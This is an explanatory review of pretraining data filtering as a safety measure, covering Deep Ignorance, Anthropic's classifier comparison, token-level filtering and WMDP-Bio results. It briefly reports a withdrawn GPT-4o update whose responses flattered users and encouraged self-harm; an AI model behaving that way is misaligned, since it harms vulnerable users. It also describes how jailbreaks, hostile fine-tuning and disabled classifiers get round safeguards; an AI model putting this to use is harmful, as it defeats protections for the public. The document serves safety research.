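# Data filtering as a safety measure for language models: what it removes, what it leaves, and what it costs

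## What is data filtering, and why do it before training?

In AI safety, data filtering means removing text about a dangerous subject, such as enhancing viruses or writing attack software, from a language model's training data before training begins. Researchers call this subject the target domain (some papers use "forget domain"), and they hope to produce a model that is ignorant of it but competent at everything else.

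A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its predictions depend on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts slightly to reduce prediction errors. A model that can answer questions about virology learned to do so by predicting texts about virology. Data filtering removes selected texts before training, which makes the model much less likely to learn what they contain.

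### Where the knowledge comes from

Language models are trained in stages, and developers can filter the data at each one. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples, most of them from the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes pretraining runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet good at holding a conversation.

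Midtraining, also called annealing, is a shorter training stage on selected text. For *Deep Ignorance*, the largest open experiment on filtering for safety, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialised material. Scientific text is concentrated in the midtraining data, so a developer who filtered only the web text could still train the model on the material they meant to exclude. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data for both stages.

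In post-training, the developer teaches the model how to respond by showing it good answers and rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks approve. The developer can also filter at this stage by keeping hazardous questions and answers out of the examples, but there is usually less hazardous material to remove. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, summarise research suggesting that post-training mainly draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining.

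Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. Much of the gain is in reasoning rather than factual knowledge. But developers also post-train models on text written by other models, and answers from an unfiltered model could plausibly teach a filtered one some of what the filter was meant to remove.

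### Why not fix the model afterwards?

Filtering before training is inconvenient because the developer may discover that the filter is bad only at the end of a long run and have to start again. Adding a safeguard to a finished model would be far more convenient, provided the safeguard remained effective.

According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a developer can constrain access to a dangerous ability, remove it after pretraining, or prevent it from developing. Refusal training constrains access by rewarding the model for declining certain requests, but the facts needed for a full answer stay in the parameters. Users can get around refusals by wording requests in unexpected ways (jailbreaks), and anyone able to train the model further can train the refusals away. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight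 AI Risk Management Framework*, point to cases in which fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller dataset, accidentally weakened a model's safety training even though the data were ordinary and harmless.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, retrains the model so that text about the target domain produces internal activations that point in a random direction, while activations for other text stay roughly the same. The model then scores badly on questions about the target domain, but it may still contain the knowledge. The best test is how quickly the knowledge returns with further training. If a model recovers a whole field after a few updates on a handful of texts, those texts cannot have taught it the field, so the knowledge must still have been in its parameters.

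Researchers keep finding that suppressed knowledge can be recovered quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the attacks and concludes that dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently undone leading methods (a step is one update of the parameters on a batch of examples). Inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands of examples, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. Tse and colleagues cite a harsher result, in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke state-of-the-art unlearning. If an attacker restores a model's knowledge of virology without using any virology text, the fine-tuning is not teaching the model virology.

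Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, argue that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them. Further fine-tuning removes this wrapper. It is unclear whether every method applied after pretraining must fail this way. Casper and colleagues say that much longer training against tampering might work better, as might using the same methods during pretraining, but that there may also be a fundamental limit.

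Data filtering aims to keep a model from learning dangerous capabilities during training. Tse and colleagues write that "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user." EleutherAI, an open-model research group that ran much of the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, explains in a plain-language post that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomber, even if it never refuses a question.

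The principle is nearly true by definition, so its usefulness depends on whether the model has in fact "never learned" the material. A filter determines which documents stay in the training data, but not what the model learns from them. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) stress in *DETER* that even sophisticated selection is only a proxy for the knowledge a model ends up with. A model can also gain the missing knowledge later, if someone puts a textbook in its context or trains it on one.

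### Closed and open-weight models

How much this matters depends on who holds the model's parameters. A closed model runs on machines the developer controls, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can screen requests and responses with separate classifiers, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts, and withdraw a model that produces harmful responses. OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that its responses flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

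An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot see what people do with it or recall the copies. OpenAI therefore could not have reverted gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year, which Casper and colleagues record at over 3 million downloads a month. If a developer ships a classifier alongside the model, users can choose not to run it because it is a separate program. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards of this kind as trivially disabled. Casper and colleagues also report that thousands of open-weight text models are variants fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

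Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, so open models may soon be able to do without supervision what closed models can do under supervision today. Open release also has large benefits for research, privacy and access, which refusing to publish parameters would reduce.

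Filtering is appealing in this setting because every copy of the model keeps its effect and there is no component to switch off. But Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make doing so laborious. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard by modifying the model.

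The case for filtering a closed model's training data is weaker, but filtering can still help. Jailbreaks still get past classifiers, and when they do, a model that lacks dangerous knowledge can reveal less. Parameters can also leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen parameters as of December 2025, but they warn that a thief would have the model without the controls around it. The stolen model would still lack the knowledge that filtering kept out during pretraining.

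### Three aims under one name

Developers who say they "filtered the training data" can have quite different aims. One, described so far, is to remove knowledge, so that the model cannot explain how to do something such as modify a pathogen or break into a network. Another is to remove behaviour, by taking out hateful or abusive text so that the model will be less inclined to write like that.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works much better on knowledge than on behaviour. A laboratory technique consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents, and a model that hasn't seen those documents cannot easily produce the facts itself, whereas it needs no precise knowledge to write abuse. This is speculation, meant to reconcile their results with less encouraging experiments on toxic text. Casper and colleagues see a similar pattern across the literature, with two complications.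 The effects of filtering out a whole scientific field seem to last, but those of filtering out a niche scientific topic do not. It is also unclear how well filtering works for hacking, because attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge.

Developers filter data mostly for quality rather than safety, discarding spam, garbled pages and duplicates because models learn better from clean text. Safety filtering uses much the same tools, hand-written rules and trained classifiers. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the owners of such tools can use them to suppress any information they dislike, including political dissent.

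Developers' own documents also blur the aims of filtering. The safety section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the pretraining text, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future. These removals may be sensible, but they would not keep a model from learning about weapons.

Early filtering targeted models' behaviour. Around 2019 and 2020, makers of large web collections dropped any page that contained a word from a list of slurs and obscenities. The lists missed hateful pages written in polite words, threw out scholarly discussion, and removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) combined a word list with a second filter. They appended a hateful sentence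 to the opening of each document and discarded the document if a language model rated that sentence a likely continuation. The two filters together removed 3.7% of the data. Models with 355 million parameters, trained on the remainder, wrote less toxic text but scored slightly lower on standard tests. Public experiments on filtering out weapons-related knowledge followed only in 2025. The most extensive was *Deep Ignorance*, which used models with 6.9 billion parameters. EleutherAI attributes the delay to the price of pretraining, which most academics couldn't afford, and to secrecy among the companies that could, which were concerned about competitors and copyright suits.

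### Testing for knowledge that nobody wants to publish

To check whether a filter worked, researchers test what the model knows about the target domain. A test on how to build a biological weapon would itself be dangerous, so they use a proxy benchmark, which tests closely related but harmless knowledge. The standard one is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has about 1,200 multiple-choice questions, written by subject experts, on topics such as dual-use virology (virology with both legitimate and harmful uses). *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) notes that the benchmark's developers removed operationally sensitive information before releasing it. Because the contents are harmless, researchers can publish their questions, their models and most of their methods, so others can check the work.

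Proxies also let researchers test filtering on models too small to show dangerous abilities. Rathi and Radford's models had at most 1.8 billion parameters and would not have shown such abilities even without filtering, so they used medicine as the domain to remove and biology as the related domain to preserve. Even in medicine, their largest model did poorly on the relevant tests when trained on ordinary web text. Because a filter cannot visibly lower a score that is already near chance, they switched to a more educational selection of web text.

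WMDP-Bio is a proxy that tests factual recall, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that real biological misuse may require other abilities, such as working with images and using software tools. They also found that always picking the longest answer to its multiple-choice questions scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they set aside the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a cloze test, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the alternatives.

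No public benchmark can show whether results on a proxy such as WMDP-Bio carry over to truly hazardous text. Such text is presumably rarer than the papers behind WMDP-Bio, which might make it easier to keep out of a model but might also leave filter builders with too few examples to recognise it by.

### What the evidence has to settle

The basic measure of a filter is how much of the target text it removes and how much harmless text it removes along with it. Removing most of the target text does not guarantee that the model will lack the knowledge in it. Casper and colleagues list as open questions whether unsafe abilities can emerge from documents that pass a filter, and whether larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, need stricter filters.

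Even if filtering does keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, a determined person may find a way round it. A user may supply the missing documents along with the question. An attacker who has the parameters may train the knowledge back in, so the filter's value against such an attacker depends on how much data, computing and skill that takes, and whether needing them would stop anyone capable of doing harm. Filtering may also damage the model's knowledge of adjacent domains such as general biology, or change how the model behaves when a dangerous subject comes up.

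There is little public evidence on any of these questions for larger models. The main public experiments used models with fewer than 7 billion parameters and harmless stand-ins for the target domain. Developers of far larger models have reported filtering for safety, but EleutherAI found in 2025 that none had disclosed their methods, how much data they removed, or precisely what effect the filtering had.

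## How is harmful material found and removed?

To filter a training corpus, a developer decides what belongs to the target domain, collects labelled examples of it, scores every document by how closely it resembles those examples, and removes the documents that score above a chosen threshold. The developer usually replaces them with other text so that the model trains for as long as it would have without the filter. Software does almost all of the scoring because no team could read hundreds of millions of documents. Because the target material is rare, most of what the software removes can be harmless even if its error rate is small.

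Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the main exception to the use of harmless stand-ins. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the company's own pretraining data, though they too tested the resulting models on proxy questions.

### Defining the target and labelling examples

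Researchers often use a benchmark to define the domain they want to target. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, whose developers had collected 24,453 scientific papers containing the kind of knowledge the benchmark tests, including the papers behind its questions. The developers had also collected 66,360 general biology papers, which served as examples of what to keep. Using this existing boundary saved O'Brien and colleagues from deciding which dual-use knowledge is acceptable. They note that anyone filtering data for a model meant for real use would have to decide this, and that such decisions usually leave grey areas that people can exploit.

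Rathi and Radford wrote their own definition of medicine, based mostly on the topics in three medical tests. It includes symptoms and treatments, medical devices, human physiology, virology and the pharmaceutical industry, but excludes psychiatry, public health, epidemiology, pregnancy and childcare. Under this definition, a page on how a virus damages the lungs counts as medicine, but a page on how the virus spreads through a city does not. Another team could reasonably classify both pages the same way, and would then count different documents as errors.

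A classifier learns to recognise harmful material from labelled examples, so it also learns the peculiarities of those examples. Nearly all the examples that O'Brien and colleagues started with were scientific papers, but on the web the same knowledge might appear in a news story, a lecture transcript or an exam, where a classifier trained only on papers might miss it. They therefore had a small language model rewrite each target paper as a lecture, an exam and an article, and did the same for some of the general biology papers. They also had a larger model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, label about 75,000 web documents, and they added texts on hacking, law, economics and other subjects as examples of what the filter should keep. The resulting training set had 198,184 documents, about a third of them in the target domain.

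### A word list followed by a classifier

The pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* has two stages because running a classifier on every document takes much more compute than searching for words. To build the word list, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B extract scientific terms unlikely to appear in general text from 15,231 of the target papers. They then asked the model to confirm that each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. To remove terms that were too common in the general biology papers, they kept only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in the target papers, which left 6,178 terms.

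The pipeline keeps any document that contains fewer than two terms from the word list and sends only the rest to the classifier. This first step cleared 91.58% of pretraining documents and 90.64% of midtraining documents, so the classifier had to check less than a tenth of the documents.

The first stage needs high recall, meaning it flags nearly all the target material, because documents that the word list clears never reach the classifier. The list's recall was 98% on labelled test documents. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that belong to the target domain, was 58% on a test set without the Llama-labelled web documents and 44% on one that included them.

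The second stage is meant to correct these false alarms. Its classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large fine-tuned on the 198,184 labelled documents. ModernBERT-Large is a language model with 395 million parameters, built to analyse text rather than write it. The classifier splits long documents into chunks and scores each chunk from 0 to 1. If any chunk scores above the threshold, the pipeline removes the whole document.

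O'Brien and colleagues used two filters to prepare the data for their main filtered models. The "strong" filter uses only the word list and removes every document it flags, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The "weak" filter handles pretraining documents the same way but adds the classifier for midtraining documents, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96%. The team also trained other versions using the classifier at both stages.

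Using both stages throughout adds an estimated 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model, and the weak filter adds 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% is used to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and under a third is used to run the classifier over the corpus.

These percentages count arithmetic operations on specialised chips and leave out the word matching, which runs on ordinary processors. Filtering takes a larger share when measured in machine time. It occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is nearly a fifth of the roughly 15,600 chip-hours used to train one model. However, a developer can reuse the filtered corpus for several models. The share should also shrink for larger models, because the compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the compute needed for training grows with both the text and the size of the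 model.

### Why most flagged documents can be harmless

When harmful documents are rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can remove mostly harmless ones. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter has 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless document in a hundred. It catches 950 of the harmful documents and misses 50. It also discards 1% of the 999,000 harmless documents, which is 9,990. Of the 10,940 documents it removes, only 950 are harmful, so its precision is about 9%.

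The same filter would score very well on a typical test set. Researchers often summarise a classifier by its F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only if both are high. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless documents, this filter would raise just 10 false alarms and have an F1 score of 0.97. On the full corpus, the same filter would have an F1 score of 0.16, because the corpus contains 999 harmless documents for every harmful one and so produces many more false alarms per harmful document.

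A developer can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. Lowering it makes the filter flag more harmful and harmless documents. The table continues the invented example, with the original filter in the middle row.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful documents caught | Harmful documents missed | Harmless documents discarded | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
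| High | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium removes about 60 harmless documents for each extra harmful one caught. Lowering it from medium to low removes about 1,000. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a model can learn from the last few harmful documents and on what the discarded harmless ones contained. False positives come mostly from adjacent domains, where the text looks most like the harmful material, so losing 5% of a corpus this way could matter more than losing 5% at random, which might have little effect.

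O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. They set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so the filter could remove documents that scored close to zero. They also trained a model with the threshold at 0.5, which cut the share of midtraining documents removed from 4.96% to 2.02%. In the pretraining text, the filter with this higher threshold removed 0.94% of documents, while the word list flagged 8.42%. If a score above 0.5 means a document probably belongs to the target domain, only about one in nine of the documents flagged by the word list belonged to it.

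The team read a small random sample of the midtraining data that the weak filter had removed. Some of it was biomedical research, including a paper on microRNA in patients with hepatitis B. But the sample also included a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a programmer's question about protecting software from copying, and a set of French translation exercises that mentioned drought monitoring. The classifier had scored all of these above its very low threshold. The translation exercises may have been misclassified because the classifier was trained only on English text.

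Finding what a filter has missed is much harder. A reviewer can estimate precision by reading a few hundred flagged documents, but estimating recall means searching the documents the filter kept. In the invented example, the medium threshold leaves 50 harmful documents among 989,060, or about one in 20,000. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' accuracy on the training data, because labelling enough of it would have taken too much work. They inferred that recall was high because the filtered models showed little knowledge of the target domain.

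Software can label a larger test set, but it may repeat the filter's mistakes. Glarou and Jaggi used the same classifier to filter medical text out of their training data and to divide web text into medical and non-medical test sets. If the classifier fails to recognise some branch of medicine, text on that branch stays in the training data and is missing from the medical test set, so the test cannot reveal the mistake. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge this risk, and they also tested their models on outside collections and benchmarks.

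### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of classifier before filtering Anthropic's data. The one that needed the least computation searched each document for a list of names associated with weapons and scored it by how densely they occurred. FastText, a simple statistical method, learned which words and word pairs were typical of harmful text. Holdout loss compared how well two language models predicted a document, one ordinary and the other either trained on harmful documents or given some in its prompt. If the second model predicted the document much better, the document was probably harmful.

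The remaining classifiers were language models that judged documents directly. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large and expensive model, which the researchers asked to flag text that broke a written set of rules called a constitution. Another was a much smaller model that they fine-tuned on labelled examples.

The researchers had no labelled documents to test these classifiers on, so they generated some. For the harmless documents, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ordinary chemistry and biology questions. For the harmful ones, they had a version of the same model without the usual refusals answer WMDP questions. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on this test, with an F1 score of 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model with 0.94.

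Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to read the whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small fine-tuned model. They also tried adding the list of names, so that either method could flag a document, but this brought no consistent improvement. When they instead added the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best test score, as a second step, models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

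The likely reason, which Chen and colleagues also give, is that the synthetic documents were unlike real ones. Each test document was a model's answer to a single exam question, and the questions came from two separate benchmarks. A web page may be long and badly formatted, and mention something dangerous only in passing. The best-scoring classifier was also judging text written by the same model or a close variant, which may have made the task easier. The researchers also suggest that harm may be hard to define in a prompt, and that the fine-tuned model did better because it could learn the distinction from examples.

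Such errors would weaken the filter because of how its stages combine. When a filter removes only documents that both stages flag, the second stage can restore harmless documents but cannot catch harmful ones that the first stage missed. If the second stage misclassifies harmful real text as harmless, it puts those documents back. This would explain why adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the filter worse. It would not explain why the models ended up slightly above the unfiltered baseline, but that may be chance.

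Developers who most want to avoid missing harmful material can instead remove whatever either classifier flags. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Pretraining* to filter toxic and other harmful web text. A language model with 7 billion parameters and a much smaller classifier each rated documents from 0 to 5 for harm, and the filter used the higher rating.

The second stage in *Deep Ignorance* could also restore documents, but O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned it partly on real web pages that the word list had flagged, the kind of document it would have to judge. They had also set its threshold so low that it restored only the documents that looked safest. Together, the two experiments suggest that the source of the labelled examples matters more than the size of the classifier, although the comparison is indirect because the teams used different data and targets.

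For its final filter, Anthropic used the fine-tuned model alone, with a threshold of 0.939. This threshold cannot be compared with the 0.0105 in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two classifiers score documents on different scales. The useful comparison is the share of each kind of document that scores above the threshold. Chen and colleagues read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. This suggests good precision, but they could not tell from flagged text how much the filter missed.

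### Filtering tokens instead of documents

All these filters keep or remove whole documents, but dangerous and harmless material often appear in the same document. When Rathi and Radford labelled medical text in a corpus of educational web pages, their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing the flagged documents would therefore discard the non-medical half as well. It would also leave a good deal of medical text in the corpus, because about 77% of all documents contained at least some medical tokens.

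A model can learn from scattered fragments of text. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, which picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them. A document filter would have to discard many otherwise English pages to remove those phrases. A token filter removes only the flagged words.

Token filtering needs a label for every token, and people rarely label text in such detail. Rathi and Radford derived their labels from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates this activity into thousands of features. Many of these features respond to a recognisable theme, such as pharmaceutical research. One language model described each feature, and another used the description to classify the feature as medical or not. After discarding features with unreliable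 descriptions, the researchers had about 600 medical ones.

They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. Requiring two features reduced mistakes, since many tokens from related subjects, such as biochemistry, activate a general health feature. They then labelled any token next to a medical one as medical too if it activated at least one of the features, even weakly, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. The label could then spread from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

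Rathi and Radford used a model with 9 billion parameters to label only a sample of the corpus, because running it over the whole corpus would have taken far too much compute. They then trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of the labelled tokens, half of them medical. This classifier has to use the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and the deciding clue may come later in the sentence. An ordinary language model processes text only from left to right, so they trained one small model to process it forwards and another to process it backwards, then combined the two models' internal representations of each token to decide whether it was medical.

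The final classifier, built from models with 224 million parameters, reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text. ModernBERT-Large, the larger general-purpose model that O'Brien and colleagues used for whole documents, reached 0.812 on the same task. Rathi and Radford attribute the difference partly to training their small models on educational and medical text. When they set their classifiers to flag the same share of tokens, the more accurate ones also filtered better.

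These scores measure agreement with labels that the researchers describe as noisy, so a classifier with a perfect score would reproduce the labels' mistakes. The researchers hope the classifier learns the general pattern and ignores the errors. In one test, they trained a small classifier on limited data and used its labels to train a larger one. The larger token classifier became more accurate than the smaller one, but the procedure failed for document classifiers. They also found that token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. This matters for subjects such as weapons, where a small model may not have enough relevant features to label individual tokens.

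Once the classifier has flagged a token, developers can use loss masking or removal to keep the model from learning it. For example, the filter might flag "inserted the catheter" in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter while the ambulance crossed the bridge". With loss masking, the model still receives the whole sentence as input, but its errors in predicting the flagged words don't count, so it isn't trained to produce them. Removal also excludes those errors, and it replaces each flagged token with a meaningless placeholder so that the model never receives the words as input.

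Masking keeps the sentence coherent, which helps the model learn from the rest of it. But the model still uses "inserted the catheter" to predict what follows, and may learn something about catheters that way. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, removal suppressed medical knowledge more strongly than masking, and token filtering harmed the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

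Token filters also have thresholds. Rathi and Radford normally chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, but also tried thresholds that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. They argue that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if its threshold is low enough, because it will remove nearly all the target material but leave enough of everything else for a sufficiently large model to learn from. Their more aggressive filters reduced performance in all areas, and their largest model in this test had 521 million parameters, so how well very large models would recover is still a projection.

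### Choosing text by its effect on the model

Rathi and Radford warn that some text may contribute to a dangerous ability without containing any knowledge of the subject, so a topic classifier would miss it. Like Chen and colleagues, they suggest influence methods as a possible alternative. These methods estimate how much each training example affected a model's answers to chosen questions. A developer could then remove the examples with the greatest effect.

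So far, researchers have mostly tested this idea on the small datasets used after pretraining, and for its effect on behaviour rather than knowledge. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies models that start to misbehave in general after fine-tuning on bad advice. The researchers removed the examples with the most or least influence, retrained the models, and compared the results with those from WildGuard, a ready-made safety classifier. WildGuard labelled the bad advice as unsafe, which doesn't help much in deciding which examples to remove first, but the probabilities behind its labels were highly informative about which examples were worse. A developer who already has a classifier may therefore get more from it by ranking documents by these probabilities than by using its yes-or-no labels.

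*Concept Influence* (2026) measures how training examples affect a model's internal representation of a trait, such as being "evil", rather than the model's answers to particular questions. Filtering by this measure removed the trait more effectively than filtering by standard influence scores. Either method would be much harder to use on pretraining data, because a developer would need to score hundreds of billions of tokens and would first need a model trained on the dangerous material to measure its effect.

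### Replacing what was removed

If a filter removes 8% of the documents and nothing replaces them, the filtered model has less text to train on and might do worse than the unfiltered baseline simply because it trained for less time. Researchers prevent this by giving both models the same amount of training. O'Brien and colleagues went through the filtered data slightly more than once. Chen and colleagues started with a larger pool of text, so that their filtered dataset could still have as many examples as the unfiltered one.

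Another option is to replace the removed text with random samples of the text that remains. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) took this approach in a study of how writing about AI affects a model's behaviour. The researchers used word patterns to remove nearly all negative portrayals of AI, and most other mentions of it, from their training data. They favoured recall so heavily that the filter flagged 9.30% of pretraining documents and 7.88% of midtraining documents. They consider the filter unsuitable for training a commercial model.

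Random replacement keeps the length of training equal but changes the mix of subjects. If average web pages replace virology papers, the model is trained on less science and may do worse at biology for that reason alone. To avoid this, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents that their weak filter removed with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. These were likely to be scientific, so the amount of science in the training data stayed similar. Any target material that the classifier missed would also be concentrated in these documents, although the very low threshold reduces this risk.

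Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful text instead of discarding it. They used a language model to turn web pages into conversations, lessons and other formats that explained why the content was harmful, producing over 100 billion tokens. They wanted a model trained on this text to know about events such as lynchings and the Holocaust and to understand them as atrocities, so they instructed the rewriting model to preserve the facts. This approach suits filtering meant to change a model's behaviour, but not filtering meant to remove knowledge, because a faithful rewrite of a dangerous laboratory method would retain the information the developer wanted to remove.

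## How much of the targeted knowledge does filtering remove?

In the three main public experiments, filtering removed between a third and nearly all of the targeted knowledge that unfiltered baselines showed on tests. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests. One filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* scored about half as far above chance as the unfiltered baseline on multiple-choice questions, but no better than chance on a cloze test. The models in these experiments were small or of undisclosed size, and the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones.

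To compare such results, it helps to measure from the guessing rate rather than from zero. A model that knows nothing scores about 25% on questions with four choices. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate the share of ability that a filtered model keeps as

(filtered accuracy − 25%) / (baseline accuracy − 25%).

If random guessing scores 25%, a baseline model that scores 65% is 40 points above chance, and a filtered model that scores 35% is 10 points above it. Filtering has removed 75% of the measurable knowledge, even though the filtered model's score is still more than half the baseline's.

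### A baseline with something to lose

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000. The filtered models trained for as long as the baseline, so the filter and the replacement text are the most likely causes of any large difference between the filtered models and the baseline. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference.

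The team trained the baseline until it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, so that there would be knowledge for the filter to remove, then used the rest of the budget for filtered versions. They also made academic text about 30% of the midtraining data.

Even so, the baseline scored lower on WMDP-Bio than other open models of similar size. It got 52.8%, compared with 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B and 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both trained on far more text. The experiment therefore shows how filtering affects a model with a moderate amount of the targeted knowledge, but not how much the same filter would remove from a model with more of it.

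### Why multiple-choice scores mislead

People who write multiple-choice questions often accidentally give away the answer. Suppose a question asks why a bridge collapsed, and the choices are "rust", "flooding", "overloading", and a full sentence about wind that matched the natural frequency of the deck. A reader who knows nothing about bridges should pick the full sentence, because writers tend to word the correct answer most carefully. This is why always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio.

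Length is only one clue to the correct answer. O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the choices from WMDP-Bio without the questions, and the models picked the correct answer 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the time. They are unlikely to have done this just by memorising the benchmark, because one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, three months before the benchmark's release.

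All three models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly in this way. The team excluded those questions and called the remaining 868 the robust subset.

The robust subset still contains some questions that can be guessed, because a question stayed in if even one of the three models got it wrong. Llama 3.3 70B's published accuracy of 54.7% means it got about 696 questions right without reading them. Subtracting the 405 removed questions, which all three models got right, leaves about 291 correct answers out of 868, or 34%. The same calculation gives 29% and 27% for the other two models. A score in the low thirties on the robust subset may therefore reflect skill at guessing rather than knowledge of biology.

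In the cloze test, the prompt leaves out the answer choices, and the researchers count the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its choice. Without the adjustment, short answers would have an advantage, because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one.

Some questions make no sense in a cloze test, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers. The team used OpenAI's o3 to find and remove 197 of these, which left 1,076 questions. A model can't compare the answers with one another in a cloze test, so the clues that help in an ordinary multiple-choice test are much less useful.

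### What the filtered models still knew

The table shows the accuracies O'Brien and colleagues report for their baseline and two main filtered models. It also shows what share of the baseline's lead over guessing each filtered model lost. The strong filter removed every document the word list flagged. Under the weak filter, a classifier restored some of those documents during midtraining.

| Questions | Baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter | Lost with strong filter | Lost with weak filter |
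|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% | 46% | 42% |
| 405 answerable from the choices alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% | 50% | 34% |
| 868 in the robust subset | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% | 47% | 51% |
| 1,076 in the cloze test | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | all | 84% |

A filtered model appears to retain more of the targeted knowledge on the full benchmark than on the robust subset or the cloze test. It scores around 40% on the full benchmark and about 34% on the robust subset, where Llama 3.3 70B would get roughly the same score without seeing the questions. Its score on the cloze test is indistinguishable from guessing.

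The differences between the two filters are probably noise. With 868 questions, chance moves a score by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, and two training runs on the same data would also differ slightly. The gap of about nine points between the baseline and the filtered models is too large to be noise.

When the classifier filtered the data at both stages of training, the model scored 35.3% on the robust subset and 25.7% on the cloze test. This more precise filter therefore removed about as much knowledge as the less precise one.

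Filtering also lowered scores on the 405 questions that models could answer from the choices alone, probably because answering this way sometimes requires knowledge of biology. A model that has read about viruses can reject three biologically implausible answers without seeing the question, while a model that hasn't can use only length and style. If these questions tested only a preference for long answers, removing virology papers should have made little difference. Excluding them makes the test less vulnerable to shortcuts, but it also discards some evidence about what the filter removed.

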